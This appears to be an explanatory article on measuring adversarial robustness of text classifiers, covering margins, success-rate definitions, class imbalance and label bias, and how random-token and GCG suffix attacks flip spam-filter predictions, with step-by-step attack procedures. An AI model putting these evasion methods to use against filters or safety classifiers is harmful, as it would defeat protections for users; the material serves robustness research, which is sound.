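# How class imbalance affects adversarial robustness evaluation of text classifiers

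## Text classifiers, attacks on them, and how robustness is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter, for example, labels each email spam or legitimate. Other classifiers sort film reviews into positive and negative, or screen requests to a chatbot for harmful content. Some people want to get past such filters, and researchers have known since 2013 that very small changes to an input can make a neural network give a wrong answer. An input altered to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. A classifier's adversarial robustness is the degree to which its predictions stay correct under such changes. To measure it, an evaluator attacks the classifier on each of a set of test texts with known labels and counts the errors.

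### From a text to a margin

Many current classifiers start from a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model represents each one as a list of numbers, its embedding. The model's last layer normally scores every token in the vocabulary. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) replaced that layer with a classification head, which gives one score per label, and trained the models further on 20,000 labelled texts for each task. One task was to tell spam from legitimate email.

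A spam filter of this sort turns each email into two numbers and predicts the label with the higher one. Suppose that it reads an advertisement for life insurance and gives 2.1 to "spam" and −0.4 to "legitimate". It predicts spam, which is right. The margin is the score for the true label minus the highest score for any other label. With two labels there is only one other, so the margin here is

2.1 − (−0.4) = 2.5.

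The prediction is correct if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative. The usual conversion of scores into probabilities gives the true label a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*)) for a margin *m*, or about 92% in this case. The sign depends on the true label as well as the two scores. If the email had been legitimate, the same scores would have given a margin of −2.5.

Attack algorithms often work directly on the margin. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, search for altered texts that bring the margin below zero by a chosen distance. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) defines the margin with the opposite sign, so correct predictions have negative values. Under either convention, a small change in the margin can change the prediction when its value is near zero.

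### Changing the text without changing the right answer

An attacker can alter a text at several levels. They can swap, insert or delete characters, as in "insurnace", replace words with synonyms or with words that a second language model suggests for the same position, or paraphrase whole sentences. They can also append a short string of tokens to the unchanged text. Howe and colleagues give an example from their spam data, an advertisement for cheap life insurance followed by ten random tokens, including "classifier", "finish" and "McDonald". If these tokens moved the filter's scores to 0.3 for spam and 0.9 for legitimate, the margin would fall from 2.5 to −0.6 and the filter would let the email through.

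This counts as a failure of the filter only because the email is still spam. If the attacker had replaced the advertisement with a note about a meeting, "legitimate" would be the correct label. An adversarial perturbation must therefore preserve the label, which means that a person who reads the altered text must still assign it to the original class.

A little noise rarely changes what a person sees in an image, but a small edit to a text can change its meaning. Xu, Zhong and colleagues point out in *Elephant in the Room* (2020) that adding "not" or changing "good" to "tolerable" can reverse the sentiment of a sentence. They asked crowd workers to judge restaurant reviews that three attack methods had altered enough to lower a classifier's accuracy from 97% to roughly 75%. Workers still saw the original sentiment in 33% to 69% of the altered reviews, depending on the method, compared with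 86% of unaltered reviews. Some of the classifier's apparent errors were therefore correct responses to a real change in sentiment.

Checking whether altered texts keep their original label can greatly reduce the reported attack success rate. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev, a model that answers instructions with a choice or a score instead of free text. They then had two other language models label the altered texts without seeing the reference answers, and counted an attack as successful only if both models chose the original label. With this check, the success rate fell from 69.7% to 36.6% over all tasks, and from 81.2% to 64.6% for text-message spam when Jev chose between listed options. The two models may have rejected some valid attacks, but a drop of that size is hard to attribute to their errors alone. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*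 (2022) proposes a "real" success rate on similar grounds, which is laborious to estimate because it counts only attacks that a reader would judge to have kept the text's meaning.

Appending tokens to a text rarely changes its correct label. Howe, Zając and colleagues observe in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), a post for the research organisation FAR.AI, that a spam email is still spam with a handful of tokens at the end. For the 2025 paper, the team also checked by hand a random sample of attacked texts from the tasks where the construction did not guarantee an unchanged label. The drawback is that anyone who opens the email will notice the gibberish. The method suits evaluators who want to be sure that every error they count is a real misclassification.

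### Two ways to count the errors

In this example, an attack appends tokens to each of ten emails, five spam and five legitimate. The margins in this table are invented.

| Email | True label | Margin before | Margin after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spam | 2.5 | −0.6 | flipped |
| 2 | spam | 1.1 | −0.3 | flipped |
| 3 | spam | 3.0 | 0.9 | still correct |
| 4 | spam | 2.7 | 0.4 | still correct |
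| 5 | spam | −0.4 | −1.9 | wrong both times |
| 6 | legitimate | 2.2 | 1.9 | still correct |
| 7 | legitimate | 0.9 | 0.5 | still correct |
| 8 | legitimate | 3.1 | 2.8 | still correct |
| 9 | legitimate | 1.6 | 1.2 | still correct |
| 10 | legitimate | −0.7 | −1.0 | wrong both times |

Write *N* for the number of test texts, *C* for the number that the classifier gets right before the attack, and *F* for the number of those that it gets wrong afterwards. Then

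attack success rate = *F* / *C*

robust accuracy = (*C* − *F*) / *N*

Here *N* is 10, *C* is 8 and *F* is 2. The attack success rate is 2/8, or 25%, and the robust accuracy is 6/10, or 60%. The two do not add up to 100% because emails 5 and 10 were wrong from the start: they lower the robust accuracy and have no bearing on the success rate. Clean accuracy, the share *C* / *N* that the classifier gets right with no attack, connects them:

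robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

which gives 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

A second filter might classify all ten emails correctly before the attack but misclassify four of them under attack. Its robust accuracy is also 60%, but its attack success rate is 40%. The two filters would be equally useful to someone who has to run one under constant attack, but someone who wants to know how easily an attacker can overturn a correct prediction would prefer the first.

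The table also shows that whether an email flips depends as much on how far the tokens move its scores as on its margin before the attack. Email 1 started with a margin of 2.5 and flipped, while email 7 started at 0.9 and did not.

The success rate leaves out texts that the model misclassified before the attack. Howe and colleagues explain that if those texts were included, nobody could tell whether an error came from a lack of robustness or a lack of ability at the task. Their smallest model reached 98% accuracy on spam but only 61% on a task that asked which of two chatbot conversations was more helpful. If misclassified texts were counted, an attack that changed nothing would appear to succeed on 2% of the spam texts and 39% of the helpfulness texts. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) also excludes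 these texts, to keep clean accuracy from confounding the result.

Not everyone follows this rule, so the same ten emails can produce quite different figures under the same name. *TextDecepter* (2020) defines the success rate as clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, which gives 20 points. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) divides the wrong predictions by the number of adversarial examples, which gives 40% if the attack produces an altered copy of all ten emails. *GenFighter* (2024) divides the successes by the texts attempted, which gives 20% if the attacker also tries the emails that are already misclassified and 25% if not. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) uses "adversarial accuracy" for 100 minus the success rate. A success rate of 25% then gives an adversarial accuracy of 75%, even though the filter gets only 60% of its emails right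 under attack. The same paper notes that text classification has no established protocol for such evaluations.

The success rate also depends on how many attempts the attack is allowed. Most attacks try many alterations of each text, and the text counts as flipped if any one of them works, so a larger budget of attempts can only raise the rate. A reported rate of 25% therefore means little unless the attack and its budget are also given.

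### Gradients, queries and a random baseline

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish white-box access, in which the attacker has the model and all its parameters, from black-box access, in which the attacker has at most limited outside access to it.

The main benefit of white-box access is the gradient, which shows how fast and in which direction the margin would change if any number in the input's embeddings changed slightly. An attacker can use it to estimate which changes will reduce the margin most before trying any of them. The estimate is imprecise because text is discrete. Replacing "insurance" with any other token changes the embedding by more than a slight amount, so a replacement that looks good on the gradient may have little effect. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) therefore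 uses gradients to shortlist token replacements, then tests them and keeps the one that most raises the model's error. An attacker with query access can only submit texts and see the predicted labels, sometimes with scores.

Gradients usually make attacks more effective. *WADBERT* (2026), a study of a classifier for malicious web requests, compares one gradient-based attack with four that only query the model, and the gradient-based attack has the highest success rate on both datasets. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which word substitutions reduced the accuracy of the Arabic model AraBERT by 7% without gradients and by 37% with them. Neither comparison isolates the effect of gradients, because the attacks in such studies can also differ in which words they may replace and how many. *WADBERT* also notes that the stronger attacks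 tended to make larger changes to the text.

Comparing an attack with a random baseline shows more clearly how much of its success depends on optimisation. Howe and colleagues ran GCG alongside a random-token attack, which appends tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary and redraws them until the prediction flips or the attack runs out of rounds. Both attacks append ten tokens in the same place, but they choose the tokens differently. The random attack also gets 1,280 rounds, against 10 for GCG on spam, because a random round takes far less compute. Suppose GCG flips the filter's prediction on 60% of emails. If random tokens flip 5%, nearly all of GCG's success needs optimisation. If they flip 55%, almost any unfamiliar text after the email breaks the filter, and optimisation adds little.

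Other papers use comparable checks. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) lists testing with random noise of the same size as the attack as an accepted evaluation practice, and criticises a published defence for omitting it. Lan and colleagues reran each unchanged request eight times and tried four ordinary paraphrases of it, to check that their attacks found more than the model's inconsistency between runs and its difficulty with rewording.

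A low failure rate in random trials is weak evidence of safety. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but a deliberate search might well find it. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) applies a fixed set of unoptimised edits to messages to test a text-message spam filter. The edits barely changed the filter's confidence in the few messages shown, which could be because the filter is robust or because the edits are weak.

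When a random attack matches or beats a gradient attack, evaluators usually suspect the gradient attack. Some defences distort the gradients without removing the weakness, which misdirects the attack's search. But the classifier's behaviour on its two classes can also affect the comparison. To fool a two-class spam filter, an attacker must make it label a spam email "legitimate" or a legitimate email "spam". These errors require pushing the scores in opposite directions, which may not be equally easy.

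In the table, both flipped emails were spam. The success rate would also have been 25% if one email in each class had flipped, or if both had been legitimate, even though letting spam through and discarding customers' orders are different problems for a company. The random-token baseline is also averaged across classes. If random tokens flip most emails of one class and almost none of the other, the overall rate is middling and doesn't describe either class. This averaging could make random tokens look nearly as dangerous as tokens chosen by gradient.

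## Class imbalance, label bias and unequal vulnerability are different things

When random tokens flip a filter's predictions on most spam emails but hardly any legitimate ones, the cause is sometimes that the filter trained on far more of one class than the other. But a model can also treat two classes unequally after training on equal numbers of each, and training on very different numbers does not always lead to unequal treatment. "Imbalance" can refer to at least four conditions, and each can occur without the others.

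### Four filters

Suppose a company trains a filter on 9,000 legitimate emails and 1,000 spam emails. The training set has a class imbalance, but the filter need not have a general bias toward the label "legitimate". If the developers count every mistake on spam nine times during training, the two classes carry the same total weight, which removes the imbalance as a source of that bias.

A second company trains its filter on 5,000 emails of each class but tests it on a day's incoming mail, 95% of which is legitimate. Only the test set is imbalanced, which affects the average the company reports but not how the filter classifies any given email.

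A third company uses equal numbers of spam and legitimate emails for training and testing, yet its filter labels a blank email as spam. This is label bias, a tendency to predict one label when the input gives little or no evidence for either. It could arise if the legitimate training emails all came from one office and resembled each other, while the spam came from everywhere. The filter would then learn a narrow description of legitimate email and treat anything outside it as spam.

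The fourth filter was also trained on equal numbers of spam and legitimate emails, and it gives a blank email even odds of being spam. But it has learned to associate certain tokens with one label. Every useful classifier learns such associations, and "mortgage" may be good evidence of spam. These associations distort a robustness test when the attack adds those same tokens.

Adding gibberish to emails can make one class look more vulnerable than the other even when the training set is balanced. Spammers sometimes pad their messages with meaningless strings to get past filters. Suppose that such strings occur in 8% of the spam in a balanced training set and in 0.2% of the legitimate email. They are then 40 times as common in spam, and a filter can learn this real association. Tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary resemble these strings. If an evaluator appends them to legitimate email,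 the filter's prediction shifts towards "spam". If the evaluator appends them to spam, the filter becomes more confident in the correct label. The legitimate class will look fragile and the spam class robust, and someone who sees only those results might wrongly suspect class imbalance. The Enron spam data, a public email collection, contain a real example of a token with this kind of association.

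Label bias is part of the margin before an attack begins, while token associations determine how far the added tokens move the margin. In the table of ten invented emails, the average margin before the attack is 1.78 for spam and 1.42 for legitimate email, and the filter gets one email in each class wrong, so there is little sign of label bias. The attack then lowers the spam margins by 2.08 on average and the legitimate margins by 0.34. The two classes are unequally vulnerable because the added tokens affect them differently.

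### How training proportions enter the score

A classifier that outputs probabilities has to take account of how common each class is, and Bayes' rule shows exactly how. For a text *x*,

log [P(legitimate | *x*) / P(spam | *x*)] = log [P(*x* | legitimate) / P(*x* | spam)] + log [P(legitimate) / P(spam)]

The left side is the log odds of "legitimate", the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "spam". In a classifier with two labels, this equals the difference between the two scores. The first term on the right is the evidence in the text, which depends on how much more often such a text occurs among legitimate emails than among spam. The last term contains only the class frequencies and is the same for every text.

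The last term is log 9, or about 2.2, when 90% of the training emails are legitimate, and zero when the classes are balanced. It grows slowly with imbalance, reaching only 4.6 at a 99:1 split. If a text contains no evidence either way, the log odds equal this term, so a model trained on the 90:10 set gives "legitimate" a probability of 90%. This is label bias by the definition above, but it is also the best possible guess if future mail has the same proportions.

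Suppose the life insurance advertisement's margin of 2.5 came from a filter trained on balanced data. With a 90:10 split and the same evidence in the text, the margin would fall to 0.3 and the probability of "spam" would fall from 92% to 57%. The margin of a legitimate email with equally strong evidence would rise from 2.5 to 4.7. An attack that lowers both margins by 1 would then change the advertisement's classification but not the legitimate email's.

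The derivation assumes that the model reproduces the probabilities in its training data. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective, pushes a model towards those probabilities, but the model may not reach them. Developers can stop training early, penalise large parameter values or weight the classes differently, and each of these changes the offset. The figure of 2.2 is best treated as a reference value to compare with the model's actual offset.

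### When an offset of 2.2 matters

The effect of a 2.2 offset depends on how much evidence the model finds in a typical text. If an email contains 10 units of evidence for spam, the offset leaves 7.8, and the filter still classifies it as spam with near certainty.

The smallest model of Howe and colleagues gives a rough idea of the scale. A model that was 98% sure of each answer, in line with its accuracy on spam, would have log odds of about 3.9, which is more than the offset of 2.2 from a 90:10 split. A model that was only 61% sure, in line with its accuracy on the helpfulness task, would have log odds of 0.45. If its training data had been split 90:10, the offset would outweigh the evidence in every text, and it would always predict the majority label.

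Larger models usually extract more evidence from the same text, so the offset should affect them less on clean inputs. It can still matter under attack. If an attacker removes 9 of the 10 units of evidence for spam, an offset of 2.2 towards "legitimate" outweighs the one unit that remains. Imbalance can therefore have almost no effect on a filter's clean accuracy and still make the filter easier to attack on one class.

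### Two classes and a cut-off

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, use a simple mathematical model to make the effect on robustness precise. Each example is a list of numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The two classes have opposite means and the same spread, and one class is *K* times as common as the other. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers, adds a constant *b* called the bias term, and predicts the label from the sign of the result. The attacker may change each number by at most a fixed amount ε.

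They prove that the sign of *b* determines which class has the higher error. If *b* is positive, the classifier makes more errors on the negative class, both on clean examples and under attack. If *b* is zero, the two classes have equal error in both conditions.

With a single number per example the calculation is short. Let the frequent class have mean +2 and the rare class mean −2, both with a standard deviation of 1. With equal class sizes the best cut-off is zero. With a 90:10 split, the general formula of Zhang and colleagues reduces to

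*b* = log *K* / (2 × 2) = 2.2 / 4 = 0.55,

so the cut-off moves to −0.55, towards the rare class. This is the log ratio from Bayes' rule again. It is divided by 4 because each unit on this scale is worth 4 units of log odds. The following figures are for an attacker who can move every example by 1 towards the wrong side.

| Class | Error before attack | Error under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
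| Frequent class, 90:10 training | 0.5% | 6.1% | 5.6% |
| Rare class, 90:10 training | 7.3% | 32.6% | 27.3% |
| Either class, 50:50 training | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13.9% |

The attack is equally strong against both classes, but it succeeds about five times as often on the rare one because that class's examples are closer to the cut-off. The rare class is not inherently harder to recognise.

Adversarial training, a common defence, makes this worse. Developers attack the model while it is learning and train it on the altered examples. In the calculation above, this replaces the mean of 2 with 2 − ε, because the attacker has moved every example towards the middle. With ε equal to 1, the bias term doubles to 1.1. The larger bias term lowers total error under attack on the 90:10 mix from 8.7% to 7.0%, but raises error under attack on the rare class from 33% to 54%.

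*Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for errors on clean examples. A robust classifier has to ignore features that an attacker can easily reverse, so it has less evidence to outweigh the same log ratio. One example in the paper has four strong features, 48 weak ones and a class ratio of about 7.4 to 1. The ordinary classifier makes fewer than one error in a thousand on either class. The robust classifier is just as accurate on the frequent class but gets half of the rare class wrong.

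The bias term can also be nonzero when the classes are the same size. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studies two equally large Gaussian classes with unequal spread, like the varied spam and uniform office mail of the third filter. With the means still at +2 and −2, and standard deviations of 2 for the positive class and 1 for the negative, the paper's formula gives a bias term of 0.34. The classifier labels an example halfway between the means as positive, so it favours the more varied class's label. Even so, the varied class has more clean errors, 12.1% against 4.8%, because more of its examples fall on the wrong side of the cut-off. This reverses the rule that Zhang and colleagues prove, which depends on equal spread.

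These models explain how an offset can arise and how it affects each class, but they are a poor guide to its size in a language model, which is neither linear nor limited to Gaussian data. Even a change in the shape of the distribution matters. Hu and colleagues find that class imbalance plays a fundamentally different role when extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian.

### Gaps between classes in image classifiers

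Researchers have measured class-wise robustness much more often for images than for text, often using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, and it misclassified 82.7% of cats under attack but only 34.3% of cars. Part of that gap existed before the attack, because the network also misclassified 34.8% of unaltered cats and 6.1% of unaltered cars. The attack success rate is therefore about 73% for cats and 30% for cars. Class size cannot explain this difference, because all the classes in CIFAR-10 are the same size.

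The same experiment includes an ordinary network without adversarial training. The attack succeeded against it on every image in every class, so all ten classes appeared equally vulnerable. A weaker attack might have revealed differences between them.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, tested whether the same classes are weak in different networks. They compared per-class accuracy across architectures, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two patterns match. On CIFAR-10 every pair of architectures scored above 0.93, and changing the optimiser or learning rate made almost no difference. They conclude that the cause lies in the images, and conjecture that a class is weak when another class has very similar features, as cats and dogs do. Agreement was lower on handwritten digits, where two architectures scored 0.64. Most of these comparisons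 measure accuracy on unaltered images, so they support the explanation for robustness only indirectly.

Unequal class sizes add a further effect. To study this, researchers delete images from CIFAR-10 until the classes range from very large to very small. In *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training*, Li, Xu and Zhang (2023) examined the labels a network gave attacked images during adversarial training. With balanced data, the predictions spread evenly over the ten classes. With unequal data, most attacked images received the label of a large class. A bias towards frequent labels would produce this pattern, because an attacker who will accept any wrong label can reach the favoured one most easily.

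Zhang and colleagues report that when the largest class had 100 times as many training images as the smallest, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 25.2% over all classes but only 10.9% over the eight smallest. These figures imply an average of about 82% for the two largest. Some of this gap probably has nothing to do with class size, because the usual way of deleting images makes airplanes and cars the largest classes, and cars are already the most robust class in balanced data. At a ratio of 10, however, the gap was smaller, with robust accuracy of 24.5% for the same eight classes and about 78% for the two largest, which is good evidence that size matters too. The larger ratio also leaves fewer images in the small classes, though, so the network may have learned less about them as well as being biased against them.

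The argument from Bayes' rule does not depend on the type of input, so it should apply to text. Text classes of equal size may also differ in robustness, but the image results cannot be used to predict how large the gaps would be. Image attacks change every pixel slightly within a fixed limit, while a text attack might add ten tokens and leave the rest unchanged. The image results also depended heavily on adversarial training, which many text classifiers never undergo.

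Similarity between classes poorly explains why one class in a spam filter would be more vulnerable than the other. In an image classifier, cats can be more vulnerable than cars because there is a class for dogs, which resemble cats, but no class that similar to cars. A spam filter has only two classes, and spam resembles legitimate email exactly as much as legitimate email resembles spam. If one class is more vulnerable, the cause must be some other asymmetry, such as unequal variety within the classes, label bias, or tokens associated with one label.

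### Keywords and class size in cancer reports

Class size and token associations can be hard to separate, as one study of text shows. Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad (2023), in *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification*, trained a convolutional neural network to identify the cancer site from pathology reports. They had 6,360 reports in 25 classes of very unequal size and kept a fifth for testing. Their attack added the name of a cancer class to every report, which required no access to the network because anyone can guess the class names.

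They chose one name each from a large class ("breast"), a medium class ("sarcoma") and a small class ("lymphoma"). Without an attack, the network classified 96% of the reports correctly. These are the results after they added copies of each word to the end of every report.

| Word added | Accuracy with 1 copy | With 3 copies | With 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| breast | 80% | 23% | 15% |
| sarcoma | 95% | 76% | 62% |
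| lymphoma | 95% | 79% | 68% |

The errors went towards the breast cancer label. With "breast" at the end, accuracy fell in every class except breast cancer, where it rose to 100%. When the researchers instead scattered 20 copies of the word through each report, the number of reports the network labelled as breast cancer rose from 134 to 878 out of 1,272. The pooled accuracy of 23% does not show this difference between classes.

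Fatehi and colleagues attribute the result to the imbalance in their data, which they think biased the network towards large classes and towards keywords. Their evidence for the keyword bias is stronger. When they removed all the class names from the training text and retrained the network, accuracy without an attack was 95%, and adding three copies of any of the three words did not change it. The classes were as unequal as before, so class size alone cannot have caused the collapse. The network must also have learned to associate the words with particular labels.

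Class size may still have made "breast" a stronger keyword than "lymphoma", since a large class gives a network more examples to learn from. But the two words also differ in how often they appear. For class names with two terms, such as "leukemia/lymphoma", the researchers found that usually only the more common term affected the predictions. "Lymphoma" occurred 90 times in the reports and "leukemia" three times. Three words are too few to separate the effect of a class's size from that of its name's frequency, and the researchers made no comparison with a balanced set of reports.

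Another of their tests supports an effect of class size more clearly. The researchers scrambled the letters of the three chosen class names wherever they appeared, so that "breast" might become "reastb". The network treated all the scrambled names as unknown words, and the method of scrambling made no difference. Accuracy fell only to 92%, but the small classes lost more than the large ones, as Bayes' rule predicts. Removing a keyword takes evidence out of the text but leaves the offset, which works against small classes. The result isn't conclusive, because a network trained on few reports of a rare cancer may also have learned fewer of its other signs.

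### Measuring label bias

The most direct test of label bias is to give the classifier inputs that contain no evidence for either class. An evaluator might submit a blank text, "N/A", a single full stop and a bland sentence such as "This is a message", and record the difference between the two class scores each time. If a spam filter gives these inputs an average score of 0.2 for "spam" and 1.7 for "legitimate", it has a label bias of 1.5 towards "legitimate". Training on a 90:10 split without any correction should produce a value near 2.2.

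An input that seems free of content may still be evidence for a label to a particular model. If many spam emails in the training set consisted of a picture and no words, a blank text is evidence of spam. Content-free inputs are also unlike most of the training data, so the model's scores on them may be erratic. Using several different inputs is therefore more reliable than using one. Including a few strings of random tokens also helps distinguish general label bias from a learned association with gibberish. If the blank and bland inputs all score close to zero but the random strings score 3 for "spam", the filter has learned that association and has little general label bias.

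Label bias can also be estimated from margins on real texts. An offset raises every margin in one class and lowers every margin in the other by the same amount, so half the difference between the average margins should equal the offset. In the 90:10 calculation with equal spread, the average margin in log odds is 10.2 for the frequent class and 5.8 for the rare one, and half the difference is 2.2, as expected. This works only if the two classes are otherwise equally easy to recognise, because the difference would otherwise reflect difficulty as well as label bias.

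If the estimates agree, the evaluator can subtract the offset from the scores and rerun the attack. Li and colleagues describe RoBal, a method for images that adjusts the scores at prediction time according to how common each class was in training. If such a correction closes the gap between the classes, label bias was probably the cause. If a large gap remains, token associations or differences in variety are more likely causes.

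Error rates by class are easy to obtain but also easy to misread. In the example with unequal spread, two measures suggest a bias towards the varied class. The classifier assigns the input halfway between the means to that class, and the average margin is 2.34 for the varied class and 1.66 for the uniform one. Yet the classifier makes more errors on the varied class, 12.1% against 4.8%. If an attacker moves each example by 1 towards the wrong side of the decision boundary, the error rate rises to about 25% for both classes. But correct predictions are easier to overturn in the uniform class, even though it had fewer errors before the attack. The attack succeeds on 22% of correctly classified examples in that class and 15% in the varied class.

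## How random tokens and gradient-chosen tokens differ

An association between a token and a label affects an attack only if the attack adds that token, and the random-token attack and GCG choose tokens very differently. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, an earlier version of the study described above, Howe, Zajac and colleagues (2024) designed the random attack to resemble GCG but without using gradients.

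### The random-token attack

Suppose that a filter correctly labels the life insurance advertisement as spam, with a margin of 2.5. The random-token attack then runs as follows.

1. Append ten tokens, each drawn from the whole vocabulary with equal probability.
2. Run the filter on the longer email. If it now predicts "legitimate", stop and record a success.
3. Otherwise discard all ten tokens, draw ten new ones and return to step 2. After 1,280 failed draws, record a failure.

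Each random draw ignores the results of earlier draws. If a suffix lowers the margin from 2.5 to 0.1, the attack discards the whole suffix, including the token that lowered it most. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 possible ten-token suffixes, and 1,280 draws cover almost none of them. The attack therefore succeeds when effective suffixes are common.

Uniform sampling from the vocabulary picks a fragment such as "ampa", which appears in one of the published examples, as often as "the". Random suffixes are therefore nearly always gibberish, and a filter that has learned to associate gibberish with spam will respond to almost all of them the same way.

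### GCG on a classifier

Researchers developed GCG to make chatbots begin their replies with a chosen phrase. To use it on classifiers, Howe and colleagues replaced the phrase with a target label. The attack minimises the cross-entropy loss for that label, which in a filter with two labels is

loss = log(1 + e^*m*),

where *m* is the margin. The loss is 2.58 at a margin of 2.5 and 0.44 at a margin of −0.6. Since it always falls when the margin falls, minimising one minimises the other.

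1. Start with ten arbitrary tokens.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each of the ten positions.
3. For each position, shortlist the 256 tokens that the gradient predicts will lower the loss most.
4. Make 128 copies of the current suffix. In each copy, replace one token with a random choice from the shortlist for its position.
5. Run the filter on all 128 candidates, keep the one with the lowest loss and return to step 2.

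The gradient makes step 3 cheap. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain that looking up a token's embedding is equivalent to multiplying the table of all embeddings by a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other. Multiplication has a gradient, so a single backward pass through the model gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. With 50,000 tokens and ten positions, that is half a million estimates. Each one has the form

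estimated change in loss = *g* · (*e*_new − *e*_old),

where *g* is the gradient at that position and the *e* terms are the embeddings of the new and old tokens.

In the pseudocode of *Talking Nonsense* (2024), the best of the 128 new candidates always replaces the current suffix, even when the current suffix is better. The margin can therefore rise from one round to the next.

Each round of GCG changes one token. If the winning positions were random, ten rounds would change six or seven of the ten tokens and leave the rest unchanged. GCG's suffix is therefore a partly improved version of an arbitrary one, whereas the random attack starts again every time.

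The two attacks use about the same amount of compute when run to full length. GCG runs the filter 1,280 times, over ten rounds of 128 candidates, and Howe and colleagues originally chose the number of random draws to match. GCG also needs one gradient per round, which adds about 2% more compute by their estimate for a backward pass.

### Which way the tokens push

The distribution of a random suffix doesn't depend on the email it follows or on that email's true label. Suppose random tokens raise the score for "legitimate" relative to "spam" by 0.5 on average. Then they lower a spam email's margin by an average of 0.5 and raise a legitimate email's margin by the same amount.

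If a classifier only added up a contribution from each token, the mean shift would be the same for every text. A language model processes tokens in context, so the size and direction of the mean shift can vary between emails. For example, ten meaningless tokens could dilute the evidence in a short email and move its class scores closer together, which would lower the margin in both classes. But the attack draws the tokens independently of the label, so any consistent shift away from the true label must come from how the model processes the longer text.

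The invented table of ten emails shows both effects. The attack lowered spam margins by 2.08 on average and legitimate margins by 0.34. Half the difference between these figures gives the shift towards "legitimate", 0.87, and half their sum gives the loss of margin that both classes share, 1.21.

GCG chooses tokens based on both the text and its label. For a spam email it searches for tokens that push the classifier towards "legitimate", and for a legitimate email it searches for tokens that push it towards "spam". If an evaluator recorded the wrong label for an email and ran GCG again from the same starting suffix, the gradient would rank the tokens at each position in exactly the reverse order, so the 256 that had ranked highest would rank lowest.

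Some of the suffixes that Howe and colleagues publish show this direction. GCG attacked a legitimate email about a failed schedule download with a suffix that included "debtors", "rheumatoid" and "pharmacological", which would suit spam about loans or medicine, but also "bijection", which would not. It inserted both "badly" and "masterpiece" into a favourable review of a television comedy. These are only two examples, and a reader would struggle to tell most GCG suffixes from random ones by eye. The difference is easier to measure in the scores.

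GCG can still benefit from a mean shift. Its initial suffix already moves the scores, and a filter that associates gibberish with "spam" will probably respond to a half-optimised suffix in the same way. That association helps the search when the original email is legitimate, but when it is spam, GCG must first find tokens that overcome the association.

### What repeated tries add

If one random suffix flips a given email with probability *p*, then *T* independent draws all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The attack succeeds with probability

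1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

For *p* = 0.1%, a single draw almost always fails, but at least one of 1,280 draws succeeds 72% of the time. When *p* is very small, the formula gives roughly *pT*, so doubling the budget nearly doubles the chance of success. Once *pT* is well above 1, success is almost certain, so more draws make little difference.

The value of *p* depends on how far the tokens must move the scores. We assume that the shifts from random suffixes follow a bell curve. The table gives the required shift as the number of standard deviations from the average shift.

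| Required shift | Success in one draw | Success within 1,280 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 82% |
| 3.5 | 0.023% | 26% |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.04% |

When the shift needed for success rises from 3 to 4 standard deviations above the average, the chance of success in one draw falls by a factor of 43. Each further standard deviation reduces the chance by a larger factor, because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster and faster. For the same reason, extra draws help little. The largest of 1,280 shifts is typically about 3.3 standard deviations above the average, and the largest of 12,800 is typically only 3.9 above it.

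A small mean shift can therefore make one class flip far more often than the other. Suppose that a spam email and a legitimate email both have a margin of 3.5, and that random tokens shift the scores towards "legitimate" by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The spam email flips if a suffix shifts its score at least 3 standard deviations further towards "legitimate" than the average, which happens within 1,280 draws 82% of the time. The legitimate email needs a suffix at least 4 standard deviations from the average in the other direction, and flips within the same number of draws 4% of the time. An evaluator who tried only one suffix per email would see flip rates of 0.13% and 0.003%, and would probably conclude that the filter was robust on both classes.

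These figures assume a bell curve, which describes rare events poorly if a few tokens have very strong effects. In the cancer reports, adding a single word was enough to change many predictions. Suppose that only one token out of 50,000 flips a particular email by itself. A random suffix has ten chances to include it, so *p* is 0.02%, and 1,280 draws succeed 23% of the time. If ten tokens can each do this, the rate is 92%. In that case, the difference between classes depends much more on how many such tokens each label has than on the average shift.

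The formula applies to one email at a time and can be badly wrong if an evaluator uses the average *p* for a mixed set. Suppose *p* is 1% for every spam email and zero for every legitimate one, with equal numbers of each. The average is 0.5%, which gives a predicted success rate of 99.8%. The true pooled rate is 50%, because nearly all the spam flips but the legitimate email never does, however long the attack runs.

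### Successful random suffixes are a selected sample

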